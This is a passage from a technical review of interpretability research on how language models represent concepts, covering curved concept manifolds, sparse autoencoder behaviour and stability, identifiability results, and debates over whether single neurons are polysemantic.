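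They also tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months. In early layers, setting the position on the circle and replacing the rest of the vector with an average changed the answers almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

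Later papers describe other shapes. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a sphere on which language models place stars and constellations. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line to predict where the line will break. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. A linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a researcher with only the probe could easily conclude that the count lies along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues see the curve as a compromise between using one dimension, which would not keep the counts distinct enough, and using 150 perpendicular dimensions, which would be wasteful.

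### Capture, shattering and dilution

If concepts can be curves, a sparse autoencoder has to rebuild them from straight directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how it does so. They model an activation vector as an additive mixture of manifolds,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal M_i,$$

where $S$ is the small group of manifolds in use, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $\mathcal M_i$, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. The vector for "It's 30 degrees on Tuesday" would be the sum of a point on a temperature curve and a point on the circle of days. If every manifold is a single ray, the formula describes ordinary superposition. The sums of convex hulls in the case for graded prototypes have the same form, with a filled-in shape for each term. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a working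 assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

An autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents $S^*$ rebuilds every point on it:

$$\Big\| x_m - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x_m)\, D_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x_m \in \mathcal M.$$

Here $D_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $z_i$ is its value. The group can have at most as many latents as the flat space around the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle and three for a helix. This limit is slightly too strict for ordinary autoencoders. Their latents are never negative, so they need at least three latents to represent a full circle centred on zero.

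The alternative to capture is tiling, in which each latent covers only part of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the parts hardly overlap, so each day of the week might have its own latent. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. Dilution uses far more latents in total than capture would need.

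The penalty on active latents favours tiling, because seven latents that each point at one day can reconstruct every day exactly with a single active latent, whereas capture requires at least two for most days. The same incentive produced absorption. But if real inputs fell everywhere on the circle, reconstructing a point halfway between two days with only one of the seven latents would leave an error of 43% of the radius. With 28 latents the largest error would still be 11%, so a continuous concept can use up many latents.

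### Latents as local detectors

Bhalla and colleagues first tested Top-K autoencoders on 48 artificial shapes, including circles, helices and Möbius strips, with four shapes present in each input. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. The shapes need an average of 2.6 dimensions each, so capturing four at once should take about ten active latents. However, the cleanest groups of latents appeared when between 8 and 16 could be active.

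In their main experiment, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each autoencoder had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and they kept the ones that explained over 85% of the variance. They then collected activation vectors for prompts that varied one thing at a time, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with 150 different temperatures. The vectors for days formed a circle, those for years formed a helix, and those for about 900 colours formed a bowl-like surface with hue varying around it. Temperatures and ages formed lines, and political leaning also varied along one dimension.

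No type of autoencoder captured these shapes compactly. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions each shape occupies, which puts the autoencoders in the dilution regime. Individual latents acted as local detectors with overlapping ranges, much like brain cells that each fire when an animal is in one part of a room. Among the latents that represented years, some followed the decade and others followed the last digit, so the latter became active every ten years. Individual latents matched poorly across autoencoders, but their joint activity described a given shape in nearly the same way.

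A researcher who inspects one latent at a time would see that it detects only a few years or a range of temperatures, but could miss the scale those values belong to. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the problem to autoencoders built on the assumption that concepts are directions. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) mentions newer designs that change the sparsity rule to allow features with several dimensions.

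### Grouping latents by when they are active

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping latents with similar directions, but this can fail because latents for the same circle may point in very different directions. Two latents that capture a circle together may be perpendicular. If seven latents are evenly spaced around it, one for each day, the cosine similarity is 0.62 between neighbouring days but −0.90 between Monday and Thursday.

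Bhalla and colleagues group latents by joint activity instead. They record each latent as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $-1$ if not, and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

$$\ln p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$ once the model has accounted for all the others. Capture should give positive couplings, because the same latents are active together throughout. Shattering should give negative ones, because one latent's activity rules out the others, and dilution gives a mixture. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same shape.

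In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three groups, but similarity of direction did not. The test used only nine latents, and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, did about as well. Applied to a whole autoencoder, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, as well as an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, the couplings alone cannot establish that a concept is continuous, because latents for dog breeds would also exclude one another even though breeds need not form a continuum.

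### Steering along a manifold

A curve through activation vectors matters more if the network uses it. Bhalla and colleagues calculated the average vector for each range of values, then moved a prompt's vector in small steps from one average to the next. For temperature, the probabilities of next words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and in the expected order.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared movement along a fitted curve with movement in a straight line, using weekdays, months, letters and ages at layer 28 of the same model. Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the intermediate values in order. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between values that were not neighbours. On the seven-day circle, the line from Monday to Thursday comes within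 22% of the radius of the centre, far from every day. On average, outputs along straight lines strayed 2.8 times as far from the model's unsteered outputs as those along the curve.

Part of this result follows from how the curve was fitted. It runs through the average vector for Tuesday, so the model should answer "Tuesday" when steering reaches that point. The stretches between the days are more informative, and the weekday circle does less well there.

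Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the weekday vector around the circle at layer 2 instead. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, like the jumps Janiak and colleagues saw between unrelated prompts. Steering at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, probably because few layers remain to sharpen the changes. For movement along the circle, Llama's output was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was only 1.1 when Gupta and colleagues combined all directions of movement.

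Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything in the gaps between the vectors for the days. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very late on Monday" moves Monday's vector towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that stating the time shifts the vector, but by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction for time of day changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the context mostly shifted all seven days together without filling the gaps.

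The evidence on weekdays therefore favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. But weekdays are a poor test of continuity, because the calendar itself has nothing between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other truly continuous concepts to future work. The temperature result would be much stronger if steering in an early layer also produced gradual changes.

A network can also contain a shape that it doesn't use for computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B stores months on a circle but doesn't rotate along it to find the month six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The addition also uses circles, but with periods such as 2,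 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar.

### Bins, tiles and landmarks

All three models can describe a continuous concept, but they have different drawbacks. A partition divides the concept into bins, such as one cell per day or per five degrees. This works well for weekdays, but for temperature it loses the differences within a bin and puts 69.9 and 70.1 degrees in separate cells if a border falls at 70. A list of cells alone also doesn't show which values are neighbours. Narrower bins help, but halving their width doubles the number of bins along a curve and multiplies it by eight in a three-dimensional colour space. The mixture of factor analyzers avoids some of this growth by giving each region its own directions of variation.

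Overlapping sets directly describe latents that respond to overlapping ranges of character counts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one latent responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 belongs to both sets. Ten such ranges have twenty ends, which divide the counts from 1 to 150 into at most 21 stretches of about seven characters each. This description is coarser than one that uses how strongly each latent responds. But Gurnee and colleagues' probes are typically off by about five characters, so the sets might lose little of what the network represents.

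Graded closeness to landmarks keeps the smooth transitions, because a value between two landmarks is represented by weights on both. However, a mixture of two landmarks lies on the straight line between them, not on the curve. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday lies at 90% of the circle's radius, and the error grows as landmarks get farther apart. A more serious limitation, which Bhalla and colleagues prove, is that when a vector is a sum of points from several manifolds, landmarks placed among the vectors stand for whole combinations, such as "Tuesday and 30 degrees". Seven days and ten temperatures would then need 70 landmarks, whereas 17 would be enough if each manifold had its own.

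Phrases that leave the day uncertain test landmarks directly. If the vector for "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday" were an equal mixture of the vectors for the two days, it should point towards Tuesday, a full day from either landmark. Gupta and colleagues found that when the named days were two days apart, such vectors stayed on average within about 0.2 days of one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle.

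The continuous shape may be better seen as the space in which concepts lie than as a rival kind of concept. Wurgaft and colleagues draw on Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, where temperature is a dimension and "warm" is a region of it. Similarly, a network could store the severity of an injury along a curve and represent harm as a stretch of that curve. The three models would then share the curve but differ in whether the stretch ends sharply, overlaps with other stretches, or fades out.

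### How common the curves are

Curved shapes may be a minority, which would support the view that concepts are directions. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 by how irreducible they looked, and the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other interpretable shapes and could not tell whether the rest were missing or their method had failed to find them. Bhalla and colleagues chose some concepts because they vary continuously, and several of these turned out to be lines, which one direction can represent. But a line in one plot may bend in other dimensions or layers. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, for the concept of age, distance along the fitted curve correlated almost perfectly with differences in the model's outputs, while straight-line distance correlated at only 0.36.

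*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) counted shapes less selectively. Each latent in its autoencoder adds up squared distances along several directions, so one latent can respond to a whole circle. In a small Qwen 3.5 model, much of the structure was one-dimensional and five dimensions were enough to describe most latents, but there was a long tail of more complicated shapes. This partly supports the reply, though the long tail could still include important concepts.

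The other reply is that combining directions can produce any of these shapes. For example, a circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats linear representation as compatible with meaning carried by an angle, provided that intensity still scales linearly. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense and object only to the claim that every concept has one dimension. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) goes further and argues, based on evidence from numerical tasks, that purely linear representations are often inadequate.

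The disagreement matters in practice when someone changes one direction at a time. Thursday lies at (−0.90, 0.43) on the seven-day circle. Adding 1 to its horizontal coordinate to make it more like Monday moves it to (0.10, 0.43), which is well inside the circle and not close to any day. The two directions describe Thursday's position correctly, but neither is a concept that one can increase without adjusting the other.

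## How far the extraction method decides the answer

The local detectors that Bhalla and colleagues found for temperature partly reflect how autoencoders are trained, and the form of other findings about concepts may also depend on the tool that produced them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single latent can match a concept only if the latent's receptive field can take the shape of the concept's region. Each type of autoencoder allows only certain shapes, so choosing a type rules out some answers in advance.

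### The shapes that latents can take

The encoder is the half of an autoencoder that turns an activation vector into latent values. A typical encoder computes a score for each latent, then replaces the scores with the nearest list of values that obeys a fixed rule. This rule determines where in activation space each latent is active. ReLU requires that no value be negative, and Top-K also requires that at most $k$ values be nonzero.

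| Design | Where one latent is active | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | one side of a flat border | those that a flat border separates from all others |
| Top-K | a union of wedges that meet at one point | those that lie in different directions from that point and need equally many latents |
| SpaDE | a flat-sided patch near a prototype | those that lie far apart |

The wedges arise because a Top-K encoder activates the latents with the highest scores. If each score is $w_i \cdot x$, doubling $x$ doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. The same latents are therefore active on insult at (2, 0), assault at (4, 0) and torture at (8, 0), and only their strengths differ. In the insulin example, the scores also had offsets, which this version leaves out, so scaling $x$ could change which latents were active.

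### SpaDE with three prototypes

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to avoid both flat borders and a fixed number of active latents. It gives each latent a prototype $w_i$ and scores an input by its squared distance from that prototype:

$$y_i = -\lambda \|x - w_i\|^2.$$

A function called sparsemax then finds the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If $M$ is the set of active latents and $|M|$ is their number, the values are

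$$z_i = \max\Big(0,\; y_i - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} y_j + \frac{1}{|M|}\Big).$$

One can find $M$ by starting with all the latents and repeatedly dropping those with negative results.

Suppose the prototypes for harm, care and neutral acts are at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), with $\lambda = 0.1$. Surgery, at (3, 3), has squared distances of 10, 10 and 18 from these prototypes, so its scores are −1, −1 and −1.8. With all three latents in $M$, the results are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. Without the neutral latent, the results for harm and care are both 0.5.

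| Act | Position | Harm | Care | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Torture | (8, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insult | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Surgery | (3, 3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blunt advice | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The number of active latents varies from one to three. A prototype is active alone if its squared distance from the activation vector is at least $1/\lambda$ (10 here) smaller than that of every other prototype. With a very large $\lambda$, almost every vector activates only its nearest prototype, and SpaDE becomes a crisp partition. Smaller values produce graded weights. Training adjusts both $\lambda$ and the prototypes, so the data partly determine how sharp the borders are.

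But SpaDE has its own bias. Its values always add up to 1, so surgery cannot belong fully to both harm and care. It also gives torture and assault identical values, so it would rebuild the same vector for both unless it learned another prototype farther out.

### What each design missed

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the designs on six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately 1 and 3 units from the centre. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE reached 1 on both kinds, though it sometimes split a cluster into parts. Top-K did rather poorly on both. All four designs had similar reconstruction errors, so comparing those errors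 alone would not have revealed the problem.

A latent scores 0.5 if it covers the inner cluster and both of its outer neighbours, since only a third of the points it covers are then correct. A better-placed flat border would take in only one neighbour and score 0.67, so the border's flatness explains most of the shortfall but not all of it. Two latents with such borders, each covering a different neighbour, overlap only on the inner cluster. ReLU latents therefore fail here only if each concept must have its own latent, and Zhang and colleagues avoid that requirement by using groups of latents.

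The next test used five round clusters that spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A Top-K autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension $d$. The other designs used more latents on clusters with more dimensions and passed 80% on nearly all of them. For Top-K, $k = 0.8d$ might be enough, because $k$ perpendicular directions can capture $k/d$ of a round cluster's variance. The experiment could not tell the two thresholds apart, because $k$ took only powers of two and, in all five cases, the smallest power of two above $0.8d$ is also above $d$.

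The results on networks were similar. In a small language model trained on an artificial English-like grammar, SpaDE's best latents matched parts of speech with an F1 of 1, while the ReLU and JumpReLU scores were lower and peaked at different sparsities for different parts of speech. The older designs had an advantage in this comparison, because Hindupur and colleagues reported the best results for those designs from a range of settings but kept SpaDE's settings from the synthetic tests. In DINOv2, SpaDE had the best latents for all ten classes of Imagenette photographs and perfect ones for a few, including tench and gas pumps. However, DINOv2's prototype-based training may favour SpaDE.

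The most important limitation, which Hindupur and colleagues state themselves, is that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. In their grammar, for example, a noun is never a verb. They treated it as a fault when latents for different concepts were active together, but latents for harm and care should both be active for surgery. SpaDE's success is therefore good evidence that an extraction method with flat borders can miss a concept, but it does little to show that networks represent concepts as partitions or prototypes rather than as overlapping sets.

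Other work confirms that no single method is best everywhere. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), one choice of coordinates raised F1 by 0.41 in one synthetic setting and lowered it by 0.45 in another that differed only in where the true features lay.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Two autoencoders of the same type can also learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained Top-K autoencoders that differed only in the seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. They counted two latents as a match if they had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the weights that detect a concept and in the direction that rebuilds it. Only 42% of latents had a match in Pythia-160M, and 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about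 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the others.

Some latents without partners were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the network uses.

*Position* reports higher agreement, with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched Top-K latents on the same model. The two results are closer than they look, because the average would also be 0.80 if 60% of latents matched at 0.98 and the rest at 0.53. *Position* also used the settings that gave the highest agreement. Agreement was lowest for rare concepts, averaging 0.51 for the least active latents and 0.96 for the most active, so a latent for an unusual kind of harm would probably be hard to reproduce.

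Published results conflict on which autoencoder design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among ReLU autoencoders, whereas *Position* found more among Top-K ones. Differences in the number of latents that are never active may explain part of the conflict. In a much larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared them with other types. Their results, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, support Paulo and Belrose's finding.

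| Design (active latents) | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Latents that reappear in at most 5% | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (62) | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU (58) | 62% | 3% | 88% |
| Top-K (64) | 52% | 10% | 89% |

The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But together they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 features shared a plane. The autoencoders found the plane, but any one latent for it reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. Bhalla and colleagues' account of curved concepts predicts the same kind of disagreement. A researcher can therefore trust the subspace more than the way one dictionary divides it into sets.

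Agreement between training runs is evidence that a method is stable only if the runs could have disagreed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that archetypal autoencoders, which build every direction as a mixture of data points, had seemed unusually stable in comparisons where the runs started from identical directions. When the starting directions differed, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries for Pythia-160M fell from 0.88 to 0.35 during training. Ordinary Top-K dictionaries reached 0.17, so the restriction to mixtures slowed convergence.

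Extra seeds also cannot reveal a fault in the design itself. No ReLU autoencoder will give the inner clusters a latent of their own, whatever the seed, and Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every dictionary they tested.

### What identifiability theory guarantees

A dictionary is identifiable if the data allow only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the latents. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains the classical condition, which uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that can sum to zero with non-zero weights. If the spark exceeds $2k$, no vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active latents each. Subtracting one such code from the other would leave at most $2k$ non-zero weights, and the directions with those weights would sum to zero, which a spark above $2k$ rules out.

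The pentagon of five features in a plane shows how the condition fails. Any three of its directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3 and only codes with a single active feature are unique. Adding the two neighbours of a feature gives 0.62 times that feature's own direction, so we can't tell from the vector alone whether the two neighbours are active at full strength or the feature between them is active at 0.62.

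*Position* adapts a theorem about learning the dictionary as well as the codes. Two dictionaries of $d$ latents must agree if both have unique codes and both exactly rebuild a suitable collection of

$$k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

vectors. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800 vectors. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, the number has almost 200 digits. Fewer vectors may be enough in practice, since Top-K autoencoders recovered 16 synthetic features almost perfectly from 50,000. But autoencoders for real networks never rebuild vectors exactly, and no known method can compute the spark of a large dictionary in reasonable time.

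*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two runs must nearly agree if the reconstruction error is low, latents that occur together on real inputs have nearly perpendicular directions, and latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Nested concepts violate the last condition. If every robin is a bird, no code contains "robin" without "bird", so the theorem does not guarantee that two runs will nearly agree on that pair, or on "poisoning" and "harm".

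Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders can have the same directions and still activate different latents on the same input. In their Top-K runs on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but of the latents active on an input in either run, only 40% were active in both. This is a serious problem for the overlapping-sets model, in which an input belongs to a set when the corresponding latent is active. Allowing latents to take negative values raised the figure to 63%, but also slightly increased the error.

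Other theorems cover easier cases. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that two almost never occur together, which removes nearly all the overlap at issue here. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows an unknown number of features and more features than dimensions, but still limits how many an input may contain. Correlations between features can distort latents even in small simulations. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), latents for features that tended to exclude another feature acquired a negative component along that other feature's direction. If harm and care rarely occurred together, a harm latent could similarly acquire a negative component along the care direction, making the two concepts look more like cells of a partition than they are.

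Low reconstruction error does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) encoded 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. The Top-K design recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

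### Evidence that does not rest on one dictionary

Researchers can still use a dictionary to form a hypothesis, then test it with other methods. As a safeguard, they can fix their predictions before seeing the test data. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, wrote its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into code and stored a timestamped record before training the test networks. A study of harm could likewise fix its predictions for borderline and extreme cases, such as surgery and torture, where the three models give different predictions.

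Intervention tests are more demanding, but their results can also depend on the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On a test that edits facts such as a city's country, these scored 0.73, against 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. The test involves learning which latents to swap, so a dictionary with tens of thousands of them may allow successful edits whatever each latent represents. The restricted directions were still partly trained, since a cosine of 0.8 allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to lie outside its starting direction. With completely random directions, the score fell to about 0.6. Training therefore helps, but a successful edit does not show that the latents are the network's concepts. It is safer to move the activation vectors directly between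 values recorded on real inputs and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

Using several tools on the same activations helps most when their biases differ. K-means and SpaDE both rely on distance, so their agreement adds little evidence. If a group of ReLU latents, SpaDE and a probe trained on labels all place the boundary of the concept "harm" in the same place on new inputs, that boundary is unlikely to be a product of the shape of one tool's receptive fields.

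Several results described earlier pass these tests. The jumps in output that Janiak and colleagues found and Abrahao's evidence against complete collapse don't depend on a dictionary. Engels and colleagues discovered the circle of weekdays through autoencoder latents, but the circle also appears in the raw activation vectors, and moving those vectors around the circle changes the model's answers. The finding that Gemma uses the first letter of "short" also passes, because it is based on a probe direction and an intervention.

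The match between k-means clusters and human categories is not evidence for sharp cells, because k-means produces sharp cells whatever the data look like. Zhang and colleagues found readable overlaps between pairs of latents, and their rules worked on new tokens. This is only partial evidence, because the pairs came from sparse autoencoders alone and nobody edited the model to test whether it uses the overlaps. Klindt and colleagues' measurements of summed image vectors support overlap without relying on a dictionary, but their sample was small.

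## Whether single neurons stand for one concept or several

Neurons are part of the network itself, so they don't depend on a researcher's choice of dictionary, sparsity penalty or random seed. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could read the concepts directly and avoid most of the problems with extraction. But many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts that people regard as unrelated. In autumn 2026, researchers began to dispute how many neurons are actually polysemantic.

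### Cat faces and car fronts

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, which lets a network put cats and cars in the same neuron simply because the two rarely interfere with each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a neuron that stands for only one concept. A neuron for "blue" would be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation would move the model's output towards or away from blue things.

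Single neurons seemed even harder to interpret in language models than in image models. Anthropic (2023) concluded from a small one-layer model that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found some neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context, but many features in superposition in the early layers.

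If a network combines concepts arbitrarily, researchers cannot tell how it classifies two things from whether they share a neuron. They therefore turned to trained dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder approximates what a layer computes from its input, instead of reconstructing a single activation vector as a sparse autoencoder does.

Some of the evidence against neurons as units of analysis came from comparisons that used the entries of a layer's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest group of units that makes Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". Using the neurons' own activations instead of the layer's output made the groups about 100 times smaller. With a better method for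 scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which made neurons comparable to autoencoder latents.

### Two poles per neuron

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated neurons. Each one reads the activation vector along two directions, which give a gate value $g$ and a second value $u$. Gemma uses a slightly different formula, but in Llama and Qwen the neuron's activation is

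$$a = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\,u.$$

The fraction is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. A strong activation usually needs an open gate, and $u$ then determines its sign. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the model's activation vector, so a negative activation adds a positive multiple of $-w$. The two signs are called the neuron's poles.

Suppose that in the harm-and-care example, $g$ is injury plus healing and $u$ is injury minus healing. The neuron's activation is 15.7 on assault, 3.5 on insult, 0 on surgery and −15.7 on bandaging. Someone who looked at its strongest activations of either sign would find assault and bandaging together and call the neuron polysemantic. But when the gate is well open,

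$$a \approx (\text{injury} + \text{healing})(\text{injury} - \text{healing}) = \text{injury}^2 - \text{healing}^2,$$

so one pole detects injury and the other healing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that strongly active gated neurons generally have one such direction per pole. Counting poles separately is therefore reasonable, although it turns some neurons with two meanings into two units with one meaning each. The poles of one neuron also cannot overlap, and surgery activates neither.

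### One main job and its offshoots

Cammarata helped establish the older view but rejected it in October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, often with minor offshoots on related subjects. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% or so are still unexplained.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool also credited it with unrelated jobs, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

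Cammarata calls the way offshoots arise recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Rosch and Mervis illustrated this kind of family resemblance with the items AB, BC and CD, where the first and last have nothing in common. A neuron can therefore have one main job, in Cammarata's sense, even if no single definition covers everything it detects.

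A chain of loose enough resemblances could connect almost any two things, so a plausible chain is weak evidence by itself. Following a neuron through training is a better check, because it shows whether the neuron responded to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that the pattern has held wherever such growth was examined.

According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), Cammarata re-examined the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and its connections to other neurons, and concluded that it responds to sharp V shapes that open outwards. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes suppress it. The V shape is a better description than "cats or cars" because it also explains why flames activate the neuron.

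Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. Neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, replaced those that had detected curves at particular angles. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, the ten neurons should instead have been arbitrary mixtures. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that single-concept neurons are the best code for a certain kind of sparse data, but that having too few neurons leads to codes spread across many neurons. The two results may differ because the theory assumes distinct concepts, whereas curves at neighbouring angles resemble one another. The features in the pentagon network were also independent, so that network had no broader category to represent instead.

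The architecture also mattered. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but in a model with more modern design features and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were.

One AI agent wrote descriptions of 200 randomly chosen language-model neurons. To test each description, a second agent, which saw nothing else about the neuron, wrote some texts meant to activate it and similar texts meant not to. Among the descriptions that allowed a proper test, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. This is good evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but the test can't show that they are complete. If a description left out something else the neuron responds to, the second agent wouldn't know to write texts about it.

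### Grouping activations by what the network does

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, classify a neuron's activations by their role in the computation. For each activation, they trace a small circuit showing which earlier neurons caused it and how later parts of the network use it. They cluster these circuits, and each cluster is a mode of the neuron. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

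*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups a neuron's activations by meaning rather than by circuit, and treats polysemanticity as widespread. Its grouped explanations predicted activations significantly better than explanations written in one pass. The two results are compatible, since texts on several topics can activate a neuron through the same circuit. A neuron with one mode therefore doesn't necessarily stand for one concept in the ordinary sense.

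The number of modes also means little without a baseline, so Tigges and colleagues include random directions for comparison. The baseline for their written descriptions was random text, and a judge model given a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active. This is an easy test because random text rarely resembles what the neuron detects. A passage about Utah would be a harder test for the Colorado neuron. In another test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired some of the damage from switching the neuron off, 73% of the most that such a replacement could repair.

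Tigges and colleagues also tested how much the weak activations matter. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. They kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

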